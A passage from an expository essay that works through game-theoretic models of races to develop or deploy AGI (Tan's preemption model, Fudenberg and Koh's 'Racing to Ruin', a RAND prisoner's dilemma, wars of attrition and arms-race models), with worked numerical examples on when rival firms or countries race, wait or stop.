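Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies preemption to AGI. Two players each decide when to deploy it, at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D, whichever of them deployed. The expected payoffs are

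Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers leading to following when the first line is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, and the two payoffs are equal when

V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

This is the preemption threshold, the value at which the players start trying to deploy first. It does not depend on D.

Tan compares this with the value at which deployment is worth its risk, meaning that the leader's payoff is at least zero. This survival threshold is

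V = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

and it rises with D. Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

If I is 1, π is 0.5, D is 10 and the follower gets nothing, the preemption threshold is 2 and the survival threshold is 12.

| Value of safe AGI | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −5.5 | −5 | −4 | 0 | 5 |
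| Payoff if the rival deploys first | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Deployment breaks even for the two players together only at 22, because they would lose a combined 20 in the catastrophe. A player that counts only its own losses will therefore deploy too early, even if it waits for the survival threshold.

In this example, each extra unit of D raises the survival threshold by 1 and leaves the preemption threshold at 2, so the region between them widens. In Proposition 3, Tan writes the width as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which is negative and falls as D rises. Reversing the subtraction gives the result Tan describes, so the slip doesn't affect the argument.

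Better safety narrows the region. If π rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the survival threshold falls from 12 to 3.75 and the preemption threshold from 2 to 1.25.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result with a different model. When the market for AGI exceeds a critical size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, places the United States and China in the suicide region already. This claim assumes that both governments expect AGI to give the winner supremacy, which a sceptic would deny.

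### What happens if nobody deploys

Tan's follower has already lost the race, since its payoff applies only once the rival has deployed. A player that is still deciding must consider a third possibility, that neither side deploys. If that outcome is worth zero, D no longer cancels.

Suppose V is 4. Deploying gives −4. Waiting gives −5 if the rival then deploys and zero if it doesn't, so waiting is better unless the player thinks the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to deploy. If D were 100 instead of 10, that threshold would be 98 per cent. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier to sustain between players who have some trust in each other. Throughout the suicide region, both mutual waiting and mutual racing are equilibria.

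Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same point. In Tan's nuclear standoff, a side that waits survives and gets roughly zero, so a larger D does discourage a first strike. With the numbers above, the threshold for striking would be 12. But the zero is the payoff from waiting when the enemy also waits, whereas the AGI follower's −5 is the payoff when the rival deploys. Much of the contrast would disappear if Tan made the same assumption about the rival in both cases.

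Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the AGI race is already under way, so a player should expect its opponent to keep racing. Tan contrasts this with a prisoner's dilemma from the RAND Corporation, in which the players can still choose not to race. The defence is reasonable if neither side can see or influence what the other is about to do. But Tan also says that a player could go back to weighing the full risk if it had reliable proof that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, which means D matters again in that case.

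Tan expects monitoring of this kind to calm the race early on but set off a sprint once it shows that one side is nearly ready. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that openness shortens a race on average. These results are compatible, because knowing a rival's progress makes waiting safer if the rival is far behind and more dangerous if it is close.

### When each side thinks it is the safer one

The cancellation also requires a player to think that a catastrophe is equally likely whoever deploys. Tan relaxes this by letting each player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading over following becomes

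π(self)·V − I + D·(π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", which is what a player thinks it gains by keeping a rival it considers less careful from deploying the technology. If each player estimates its own chance of deploying safely at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.4, and D is 10, the premium is 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so each would rather deploy than let the other do so even if AGI had no economic value.

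Now D pushes the players towards deployment. Some people hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into slowing down. If such a disaster made both players in Tan's model raise their estimate of D from 10 to 20, the preemption threshold would stay the same if they thought themselves equally safe, but the saviour premium would double to 4 if each thought itself the safer.

The players' beliefs can't both be right. Suppose they agreed that one has a 0.6 chance of deploying safely and the other 0.4. The safer player would still have its premium of 2, but the less safe player would know that deploying first made a catastrophe more likely. By Tan's formula, the less safe player would prefer to lead only if V were above 7.5. Open disagreement about who is safer therefore encourages both players to race, and agreement would restrain the less safe one.

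Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of this reasoning, since each has justified building advanced AI by pointing to the dangers of leaving it to others. Such statements don't show how much the belief drives the decision, because a company racing for profit would also have good reason to make them.

A player's confidence in its own safety can also weaken Tan's proposed remedy, which is to make the deployer liable for a catastrophe. If the players agree that π is 0.5, a liability of 20 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 22, the level that is best for the two together. But a player that puts its own chance of safety at 0.9 expects to pay only 2.

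In Tan's formula, the deployer pays only if disaster strikes, but the text describes a deposit that a player forfeits by deploying without a safety certificate, whatever happens afterwards. A deposit of 10 would then have the same effect as the liability of 20, and a player's trust in its own system wouldn't reduce the payment it expects to make. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit on the scale of a global catastrophe and treats the result as a direction for policy, not a target.

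### When the rivals disagree about the prize

Tan's players agree about V, but the following extension, which is not in Tan's paper, lets them disagree about it openly. Suppose the believer thinks AGI is worth twice as much as the sceptic does, and both valuations grow by 5 per cent a year. They agree that π is 0.5 and D is 10. As in Tan's model, each side deploys as soon as leading becomes better than following, unless it knows it can safely wait.

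The believer's value reaches the preemption threshold of 2 about 14 years before the sceptic's does. In preemption games between unequal rivals, the stronger one can generally wait past the first date when leading beats following, until just before the weaker one would move. A believer that knows its rival is a sceptic can therefore wait until its own value is almost 4 and the sceptic's is almost 2.

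The believer gains a great deal by waiting to deploy at 4 instead of 2. Deploying at 2 gives it a payoff of −5. Deploying at 4 gives −4, which is worth only −1 today because it is 14 years away and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from postponing the possible catastrophe, so D does influence the believer while it has time to wait. If the believer waited any longer, the sceptic would deploy first and the believer would get −5, or −1.25 today.

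The date of deployment therefore depends on the sceptic's estimate. If the sceptic came to share the believer's view, the threat of preemption would bring deployment forward by 14 years, while halving the sceptic's estimate would delay it by 14 years. Raising only the believer's estimate usually makes no difference, because the believer still waits until the sceptic is about to move. But if the believer's estimate is more than twelve times the sceptic's, the believer deploys before the sceptic is ready to move, because even with no rival it would want to deploy once its value reached 24.

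All this depends on what the believer knows about its rival. A believer that wrongly takes the sceptic for another believer deploys when its value is 2, 14 years sooner than it needs to. One that is unsure can still wait for most of that time. If it thinks there is an even chance that its rival is a believer with the same doubts, then in equilibrium each believer deploys at a random moment while its value is between 3.75 and 4. If it is 90 per cent sure that its rival is a believer, the range starts at about 3.3. Even a small chance that the rival is a sceptic makes waiting attractive, because deploying early brings forward a possible catastrophe and gains little over coming second.

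Weeds reports that Lambrecht and Perraudin found a similar pattern among firms that hide their investment costs. These firms wait past the point where investment breaks even, but not as long as they would with no rival.

The sceptic would like the believer to know that it is a sceptic, because an early catastrophe would harm it too. Telling the believer may not be enough, because a rival that was secretly a believer would also want to pass as a sceptic so that it could deploy first.

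### When coming second has advantages

The results so far assume that the second to deploy gets nothing. If the follower keeps a quarter of the value, the preemption threshold in Tan's example rises from 2 to 4, and the survival threshold rises from 12 to 16 because the leader keeps less. A larger share for the follower therefore delays deployment but at first widens the suicide region. The two thresholds meet, at 22, only when the follower gets 45 per cent. Tan suggests that a treaty could guarantee such a share. A follower that could copy the technology quickly might get that share without a treaty.

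Waiting may also make the technology safer. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, but holds it fixed when comparing leading with following. That is correct if the rival is about to deploy, because there is no time for more research. If both sides would wait another year, the benefit could be large. For example, if π is 0.5 and a year of research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk, each player's expected loss from a catastrophe falls from 5 to 4.75.

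A side that waits can also learn from its rival's deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system in either of two periods. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits tests its system privately, which may reveal a flaw. It also sees how its rival's system performed, which is informative if the two systems are similar. But a rival that has already deployed a safe system keeps more than half of the market.

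Suppose a safe system earns 100 a period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it 100 in liability. There is a 60 per cent chance that both systems share a dangerous flaw, and otherwise both are safe. The table gives one firm's expected profit in two cases, calculated with Choi and colleagues' formulas. In the first, the early firm keeps 90 per cent of the market and tests catch 90 per cent of flaws. In the second, the early firm keeps 60 per cent and tests catch 75 per cent.

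| | Large lead, good tests | Small lead, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy at once | 10 | 10 |
| Both wait | 14 | 7 |
| This firm deploys, rival waits | 16 | 4 |
| This firm waits, rival deploys | 4 | 16 |

With a large lead and good tests, each firm does better by deploying at once, whatever the other does, so both deploy and earn 10, though they would have earned 14 if both had waited. With a small lead and weaker tests, each does better by waiting for the other to take the risk, so both wait and earn 7, when they would have earned 10 if both had deployed.

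For intermediate values, there can be two equilibria, one in which both firms deploy and one in which both wait. Choi and colleagues attribute the first to the fear of missing out, since each firm deploys only because it expects the other to.

They also find that as the chance of a flaw rises, the firms go from deploying too early to waiting too long, until the risk is high enough that both wait and are right to do so. Danger restrains these firms, unlike Tan's players, because the harm falls on whichever firm deploys. The benefit of waiting also depends on the firm surviving its rival's mistake and on being able to withdraw the technology afterwards. Both conditions could hold for a system that leaks data or crashes a market, but a follower would learn nothing useful from a catastrophe that destroyed it too.

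A rival's failure to deploy can also be informative. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms that look for flaws in a project of unknown quality and race to invest first. If some flaws stay secret, a firm that is first has to consider whether its rivals held back because they found one. This gives it a reason to delay and check further, although competition for a winner-take-all prize still drives every firm's expected profit to zero. Like the survivor's curse, this worry disappears when the rivals disagree openly.

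## A game of who stops first when the rival may never stop

In a war of attrition, each side hopes that the other will move first, whereas in a preemption game each side fears it. Both sides in a war of attrition incur losses for as long as the contest lasts, and the side that holds out longer takes the prize. According to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining.

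A race for a dangerous technology can turn into a similar game. Once the danger is high enough, both sides may want the race to end, but each may wait for the other to stop first.

### Two firms in a market with room for one

*A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986) studies two firms that share a market and choose only when to leave it. Each knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, so each firm becomes more pessimistic about outlasting the other.

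The classic war of attrition has many equilibria. In one of them, the first firm plans to stay forever and the second leaves immediately, so the first firm loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. Fudenberg and Tirole assumed that either firm might have costs so low that it would stay whatever its rival did. A firm that planned to stay forever would then risk losing money indefinitely against a rival that never left, and this risk eliminates all but one equilibrium.

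Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, tested a simplified version in a laboratory. A firm earned 100 points a second while both were in the market and 400 once it was alone. Its cost per second was a random number that only it knew. A firm with a cost below 100 made a profit even with a rival present, so it had no reason to leave. Any other firm should stay until the loss from one more moment equals the expected gain from the chance that its rival leaves in that moment. Solving their equation gives these exit times, in seconds:

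| Firm's cost | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs range from 95 to 405 | 87 | 30 | 9 |
| Costs range from 40 to 460 | 63 | 23 | 7 |

The firm with the higher cost leaves first. With the wider range of costs, the chance that a rival will never leave rises from 2 to 14 per cent, and the other firms give up sooner.

Nearly 200 subjects played 3,800 of these contests. Once subjects had some practice, the higher-cost firm left first in 76 per cent of contests and the lower-cost firm in 18 per cent, while the rest timed out. Contests also ended sooner when costs had the wider range, as the theory predicts.

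### Whether the keener side lasts longer

In the classic game, the side that values the prize more may be more likely to leave first. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) gives an example in which one side values the prize at 10, the other values it at 5, and staying costs each side 1 a year. In one equilibrium, both leave at random dates. The side with a value of 5 is willing to stay only if its rival leaves at a rate of at least 20 per cent a year, because 0.2 × 5 just covers the yearly cost. The side with a value of 10 needs its rival to leave at a rate of only 10 per cent. The side with the higher value therefore leaves at twice the rate of the other and wins only a third of the time.

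Levin found this strange and showed that it disappears if each side has a small chance of being a type that never quits. If that chance is 1 per cent for each side, his formulas imply that the side with the lower value quits immediately 90 per cent of the time, and the side with the higher value wins about 93 per cent of contests. A side has no reason to stay once it is sure that its rival will never quit, so both sides must become sure on the same date. After the start, the side with the lower value quits at a slower rate, so the dates match only if it usually quits immediately.

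In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) studied a contest in which each side's valuation of the prize is private. If there is a very small chance that a side must fight forever, the side with the weaker reputation almost always quits at once, even when it values the prize more. In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, Myatt (2025) adds that uncertainty about a side tends to make it stronger, because its strength depends on how likely its rival thinks it is to value the prize very highly.

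In all these games, a sceptic facing a stubborn believer gives up, and the contest ends. A shared danger can reverse this.

### A race that both sides would like to end

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask why rivals who all want to stop might fail to.

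In the model, two firms, which could also be countries, advance a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop. A firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profits rise with its own level of technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may wipe out both firms' profits for good, at a hazard rate that depends on the leader's level. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

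Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. If the firm stops too, it keeps its current profit π forever, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. If it continues for a short time dt, it raises that value by a proportion g·dt but loses all of it with probability λ·dt, where g is the proportional gain from advancing and λ is the disaster hazard. So it should continue as long as g is greater than λ. The discount rate drops out because the gain and the loss are both proportional to π/r.

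Fudenberg and Koh can't always determine exactly where two firms that are still racing will stop, but they can set limits. To find the upper limit, they imagine a firm that always thinks its rival is about to stop, although the rival keeps pace. This firm overestimates the gain from continuing because it expects every advance to put it ahead. If the two firms in the race see each other's stops immediately, they never go beyond the level at which the imagined firm would stop. At that level, each firm knows that if it stopped, its rival would also stop, and continuing can't earn it more than the imagined firm expects.

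The lower limit is the level at which a monopolist, here a firm whose rival never left level zero, would stop. The last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist, because the model assumes that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from advancing.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize. Each firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3 as its technology advances, and its share depends on its lead. When the firms are level, a small advance also raises a firm's share at a proportional rate of 0.5, so g, the sum of the two rates, is 0.8. The hazard at level t is 0.2·exp(0.4t), which reaches 0.8 when t is 3.5. For the monopolist, g is 0.3 + 1/(exp(t) + 1), which falls as t rises and equals the hazard when t is 1.9.

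| | Best common level for the pair | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of technology | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Hazard at that level | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Chance of disaster on the way | 22% | 44% | 78% |

If the firms advance together, their shares don't change and their profits grow only at 0.3, so they would do best together by stopping at 1.0. The other 0.5 is what each hopes to take from its rival. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate, in which one firm has the role of stopping first, both continue to 3.5. More generally, firms either stop together at the upper limit or stop separately below it, because if they stopped together any earlier, each would gain by going a little further once the other had stopped.

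The upper limit depends on firms stopping permanently. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, the threat of restarting might make a race continue past this limit, but it might also support an agreement to stop earlier.

The upper limit also depends on the danger ending when the race does. If the hazard instead stays at the level it has reached, the firms compare g with λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises. In the example, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, so the upper limit disappears. A firm that already faces a high risk of disaster has less future to protect, so a further rise in the hazard deters it less.

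### When a stop takes time to notice

To study slow detection, Fudenberg and Koh use a case in which the incentives are the same at every level. A year of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.5, and a year of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The disaster hazard is 1 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Since the hazard is higher than the gain, each firm would stop immediately if it knew that the other had stopped. For a firm with a current profit of 1 a year, the possible outcomes are worth:

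- 10 if both stop now, which is 1/0.1
- 1.18 if both race until disaster, which is 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25)
- 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never does, which is 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25)

A firm that stops while its rival keeps racing faces the same danger as before and also falls behind. The danger therefore gives it no reason to stop, as with the follower in Tan's model.

A firm that stops first is in this position until its rival notices. Stopping first is still better than racing forever if the average delay in noticing is under 15 years. With a longer delay, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, although each knows that the other would prefer to stop. Even if the hazard were only just above 0.5, the limit would be about five years. A rival would probably notice the closure of a major programme sooner than that, so slow detection alone is unlikely to keep two cautious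 sides racing.

Slow detection can still delay the end of the race. Each side would rather stop second, because it gains a lead after its rival stops, so the race ends with a war of attrition. This war is short if each side quickly detects that the other has stopped. With an average detection delay of about five weeks, stopping second is worth roughly 0.6 more than stopping first, and each side loses about that much if both race for another month. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast, the average overshoot beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

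### A rival that no risk deters

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each side may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A cautious side can't tell in advance which type it faces.

A rival of this kind could instead be a believer so convinced of the prize that no risk deters it. This reading extends their model and doesn't require the rival to be irrational. If the believer thinks a year of progress raises its profits at a rate above 1, it expects the gain to exceed the hazard of 1 and would carry on even if the other side had stopped. It may still prefer a joint stop, because another side that keeps pace reduces its gain by 0.25. But if it expects a gain above 1.25, it prefers racing to any kind of stop. A side that expects a gain of only 0.5 would also prefer racing if it thought the hazard was below 0.25.

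If the two disagree openly, all the cautious side needs to know about its rival is whether it will ever stop.

Two cautious sides can end the race by both stopping on an agreed date, though each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Alternatively, one side can stop first and hope that its rival is also cautious and will follow when it finds out.

Faster detection makes stopping first less risky, because a cautious rival follows sooner. But it undermines the agreed date, because a side loses less by waiting for proof. The table shows what each plan is worth to a cautious side that thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is cautious too.

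| Average time to notice a stop | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race on until there is proof that the rival stopped | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Stop first | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The first two rows assume that a cautious rival stops on the agreed date, and the last two assume that it keeps racing unless it learns of a stop.

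When news takes four years, keeping the agreement is worth more than waiting for proof, so the agreement can hold. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither side wants to stop first. When news takes one year, each side would rather wait for proof, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is still too risky, so both sides race until disaster. When news takes three months, the agreed date is still unworkable, but stopping first is better than racing forever, so one side can stop and the other follow.

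At this level of trust, the agreement fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when it falls below about seven months. A monitoring system that cuts the delay from four years to one would therefore make things worse. This result applies only to sides that are over 90 per cent sure their rival will never stop. With more trust, faster detection can make stopping first attractive before the agreement fails.

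### How much suspicion makes a cautious side race

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because even two cautious sides race forever. When trust is moderate, two cautious sides may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, the probability that they race forever is below one, but it may still be above zero.

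The boundaries depend on two comparisons. If the rival never stops, a cautious side that stops loses 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. If the rival is cautious, stopping on the agreed date gains what would have been lost by waiting for proof, and stopping first gains the difference in value between a race that ends and one that doesn't. When it takes two years on average to notice a stop, these gains are 4.5 and 2.1. Both are several times the possible loss, so stopping is the better choice unless the cautious side thinks it very likely that the rival will never stop.

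The next table gives the boundaries for that two-year delay. The second column is Fudenberg and Koh's own example, and the others apply their formulas to different numbers. Suspicion is the probability a cautious side assigns to its rival being the type that never stops.

| Gain from a year of progress | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster hazard per year | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
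| Two cautious sides always race if suspicion is above | 96% | 91% | 83% | 62% |
| They are not certain to race if suspicion is below | 92% | 83% | 76% | 62% |

In the last column the two boundaries coincide, so there is no middle zone.

Mild suspicion that the rival will never stop does not force a cautious side to race in any of these cases. The side can tolerate more suspicion when the race is more dangerous, because racing is worth less and it loses less by stopping alone. A sceptic that expects little from the technology is also harder to draw into the race. Suspicion does the most harm when the prize is attractive and the hazard is only slightly greater than the gain.

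Fudenberg and Koh also put an upper limit on the chance that two cautious sides race forever in the high-trust zone. The limit is the square of the boundary odds divided by the actual odds that a rival is cautious. In their example, the boundary odds are 0.21 and a side that thinks its rival equally likely to be either type has odds of 1, so the chance is at most about 4 per cent.

The race is dangerous even when each side has little suspicion that the other is a believer, the type that never stops, because a cautious side may still be facing one. If each side independently has an even chance of being a believer, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one is. In that case, the race continues until disaster, whatever the other side does.

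### Why a stubborn rival has the opposite effect in a market

In Oprea and colleagues' market, firms quit sooner when a rival was more likely never to leave, since quitting stopped their losses whoever remained. In *Racing to Ruin*, a greater chance of such a rival makes a cautious side keep going, because quitting the dangerous race would lose it ground without making it any safer.

The reversal therefore depends on how much of the danger a side escapes by stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, it escapes none. Their model could be extended so that stopping removes part of a side's risk, perhaps because some accidents would harm only the developer. With a gain of 0.5 and a hazard of 1, a cautious side would then do better to stop, even against a rival that never will, if stopping removed more than half of its risk.

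The cost of racing also matters. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing extra to keep advancing, whereas a firm in a war of attrition pays for every moment it stays. If racing used up more than about 37 per cent of a side's current profits each year, a cautious side in the example would again prefer to drop out against a rival that was certain to continue, as the sceptic does in an ordinary war of attrition, though the disaster could still harm it.

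## Racing because the rival is thought to believe in the prize

A country may speed up its AI programme because it expects its rival to do the same, even if it has little interest in reaching AGI first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), sets out a small model in which this can happen. The two countries in the model choose once, at the same time, how fast to go, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms decide when to stop.

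At the baseline speed, a country takes its usual precautions. It accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A. The other receives a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, from accidents, misuse and conflict when AGI arrives.

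If the rival stays at the baseline, a country that also stays there expects a payoff of (A + B)/2, and a country that accelerates expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If the rival accelerates, the country expects (A + B)/2 − c from accelerating too and xA + (1 − x)B − c from not doing so. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B). The cost c cancels, as the cost of catastrophe did for Tan's follower, because the country bears it either way.

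Let g be (0.5 − x)(A − B), the amount a country expects to gain by improving its odds. If g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline. If g is less than c, it is a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching its rival, so both staying at the baseline and both accelerating are equilibria.

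The table shows one country's expected payoff when A is 12, B is 2 and x is 0.3, so that g is 2.

| | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 7 | 7 |
| This country accelerates alone | 8 | 4 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 2 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 4 | 0 |

### One believer is enough

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and leave "differing perceptions" to future work. The results below for countries with different beliefs extend their model and are not their findings.

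Let c be 5 and x be 0.3. The sceptic thinks that A is 12 and B is 2, so its g is 2. The believer agrees about B but thinks that A is 42, so its g is 8. The believer accelerates whatever the sceptic does. The sceptic expects this, so it accelerates too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Two sceptics could have stayed at the baseline, with an expected payoff of 7 each.

The sceptic still doesn't share the believer's view of the prize. In the lottery contest, a sceptic facing a keener rival cut back because it had to give something up for each unit of effort. Here, it loses no more by going faster than it would lose anyway.

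The race also leaves the believer worse off. Its chance of winning is one half whether both rivals accelerate or neither does, but by its own estimate it expects 17 if both accelerate and 22 if neither does. It would therefore sign an enforceable agreement to stay at the baseline, whereas the most convinced believer in Fudenberg and Koh's race would reject any joint stop.

The believer might even hold back without an agreement if it had to make a public, permanent choice first. The sceptic would match that choice, so the believer would expect 22 from holding back and 17 from accelerating. But if the sceptic committed to the baseline first, the believer would accelerate alone and expect 25.

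In this model, a sceptic is more restrained than the believer only if it doubts that the winner gains much over the loser, or that going faster improves its odds. Suppose a country agrees with the believer about A, B and c but thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that anyone will ever build AGI. All its payoffs shrink to a fifth, including the expected loss from a catastrophe, so it makes the same choices as the believer. A country that thinks AGI is distant also makes the same choices, because it discounts the prize and the danger equally.

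### How much suspicion it takes

A sceptic may not know whether its rival will accelerate. If it puts the chance at q, accelerating gains it g but also brings on the cost c in the cases where the rival would have held back. It therefore accelerates if g is greater than (1 − q)c, or

q > 1 − g/c

With g at 2 and c at 5, the threshold is 60 per cent.

| Winner's advantage, A − B | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 or more |
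|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 or more |
| Accelerates if q is above | 80% | 60% | 20% | Any level |

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained. In RAND's model, both claims hold when g is less than c, and the confidence a country needs is g/c, which is 40 per cent for this sceptic.

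When g is greater than c, no amount of confidence is enough. Wagman wants a pact with enforceable brakes that would work without trust, and the model roughly indicates how strong they must be. The believer gains 3 by accelerating against a restrained rival, so a penalty above 3 would keep it at the baseline if the sceptic stayed there too.

### What keeps a sceptic out

In RAND's model, the shared cost is a country's only cost of accelerating. Adding a private cost, such as the price of chips, can keep a sceptic out, as it could in Fudenberg and Koh's race. If accelerating has a private cost of 2.5, the sceptic loses 0.5 by following an accelerating rival, so it stays at the baseline even if it is certain that the rival will race. The believer still accelerates, because it gains 8 − 5 − 2.5 = 0.5.

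Any private cost greater than g keeps the sceptic out. With a smaller one, the sceptic still accelerates if it thinks the rival is likely enough to do so, but the threshold is higher. A private cost of 1 raises it from 60 to 80 per cent.

A private cost also makes doubts about feasibility matter. If the sceptic thought there was only a 20 per cent chance of AGI, it would expect to gain 0.4 by improving its odds, but it would still have to pay for the chips in full. At a private cost of 1, it would stay out of a race it would have joined had it been sure of AGI.

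A country might also hold back because a second reckless programme adds to the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the whole of c applies as soon as one country accelerates, though they acknowledge that the risk may be greater when both do. The sceptic stays at the baseline if the extra harm to it is greater than g.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found an outcome of this kind in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For some parameter values, the leading state pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the state behind it races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

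### When both are sceptics

Two sceptics can end up racing each other. Suppose each has a g of 2 and faces a shared cost of 5 but no private cost. If each thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to be a believer, both accelerate.

Correcting that mistake may not stop them from racing. Suppose each country's intelligence services convince it that the other is a sceptic, but each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other still takes it for a believer. A sceptic that thinks it faces a believer accelerates. Each country therefore sees at least an 80 per cent chance that its rival will accelerate, so it accelerates too, even though it knows that the rival has no great desire for the prize.

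The same problem can arise even when each country knows that its rival correctly sees it as a sceptic, because it may suspect that the rival doesn't realize it knows this. The doubt disappears only when it is common knowledge that both are sceptics, and even then it is still an equilibrium for both to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they have coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the risks.

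As in the race to deploy first, a sceptic can't solve the problem by announcing its doubts, because a believer would also want to seem sceptical.

### How a few committed types can start an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied two countries that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. A country would almost always prefer that neither armed, but there is a small chance that it is a committed type, which arms whatever its rival does. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which this small chance makes an arms race certain.

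The same can happen in RAND's model. Suppose c is 5 and each country's g is private and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 5.5. A country accelerates regardless of what its rival does only if its g is above 5, which has a 9 per cent chance. But a 9 per cent chance that the rival accelerates is enough to make a country accelerate if its g is above 4.55. Including those countries raises the chance to 17 per cent, which is enough to make any country with a g above 4.13 accelerate, and so on.

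| Steps of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates if g is above | 5.00 | 4.55 | 4.13 | 3.76 | 1.93 | 0.74 |
| Chance that a country accelerates | 9% | 17% | 25% | 32% | 65% | 86% |

The process never stops, so in equilibrium every country accelerates, however small its g. If g ranged only up to 5.05, the chance of a committed type would be 1 per cent and the result would be the same.

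The fear spreads because there are countries at every level of eagerness. If instead a country had a 9 per cent chance of having a g of 8 and otherwise had a g of 2, two sceptics could both stay at the baseline, because a sceptic accelerates only when it thinks the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to accelerate. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's cautious sides could tolerate a good deal of suspicion that the rival would never stop, because they are all alike. A government worried about escalation should therefore ask how many moderately eager factions could come to power in the other country, as well as how likely a fanatical faction is to do so.

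Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk can prevent the race, even if the messages don't directly affect payoffs and commit nobody. When committed types are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. In this equilibrium, fairly eager countries talk tough, because arming costs them little and they fear being caught unarmed. The most eager talk as softly as the peaceful ones, hoping to arm against an unprepared rival. Two countries that both sound peaceful can therefore rule out the fairly eager types, and the remaining risk of a committed type is too small to make a peaceful country arm.

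It is unclear whether talk would work as well in RAND's model. Every country in that model loses the same amount, c, in a race, so a fairly eager country has less reason to reveal how eager it is.

### When AGI could arrive in any year

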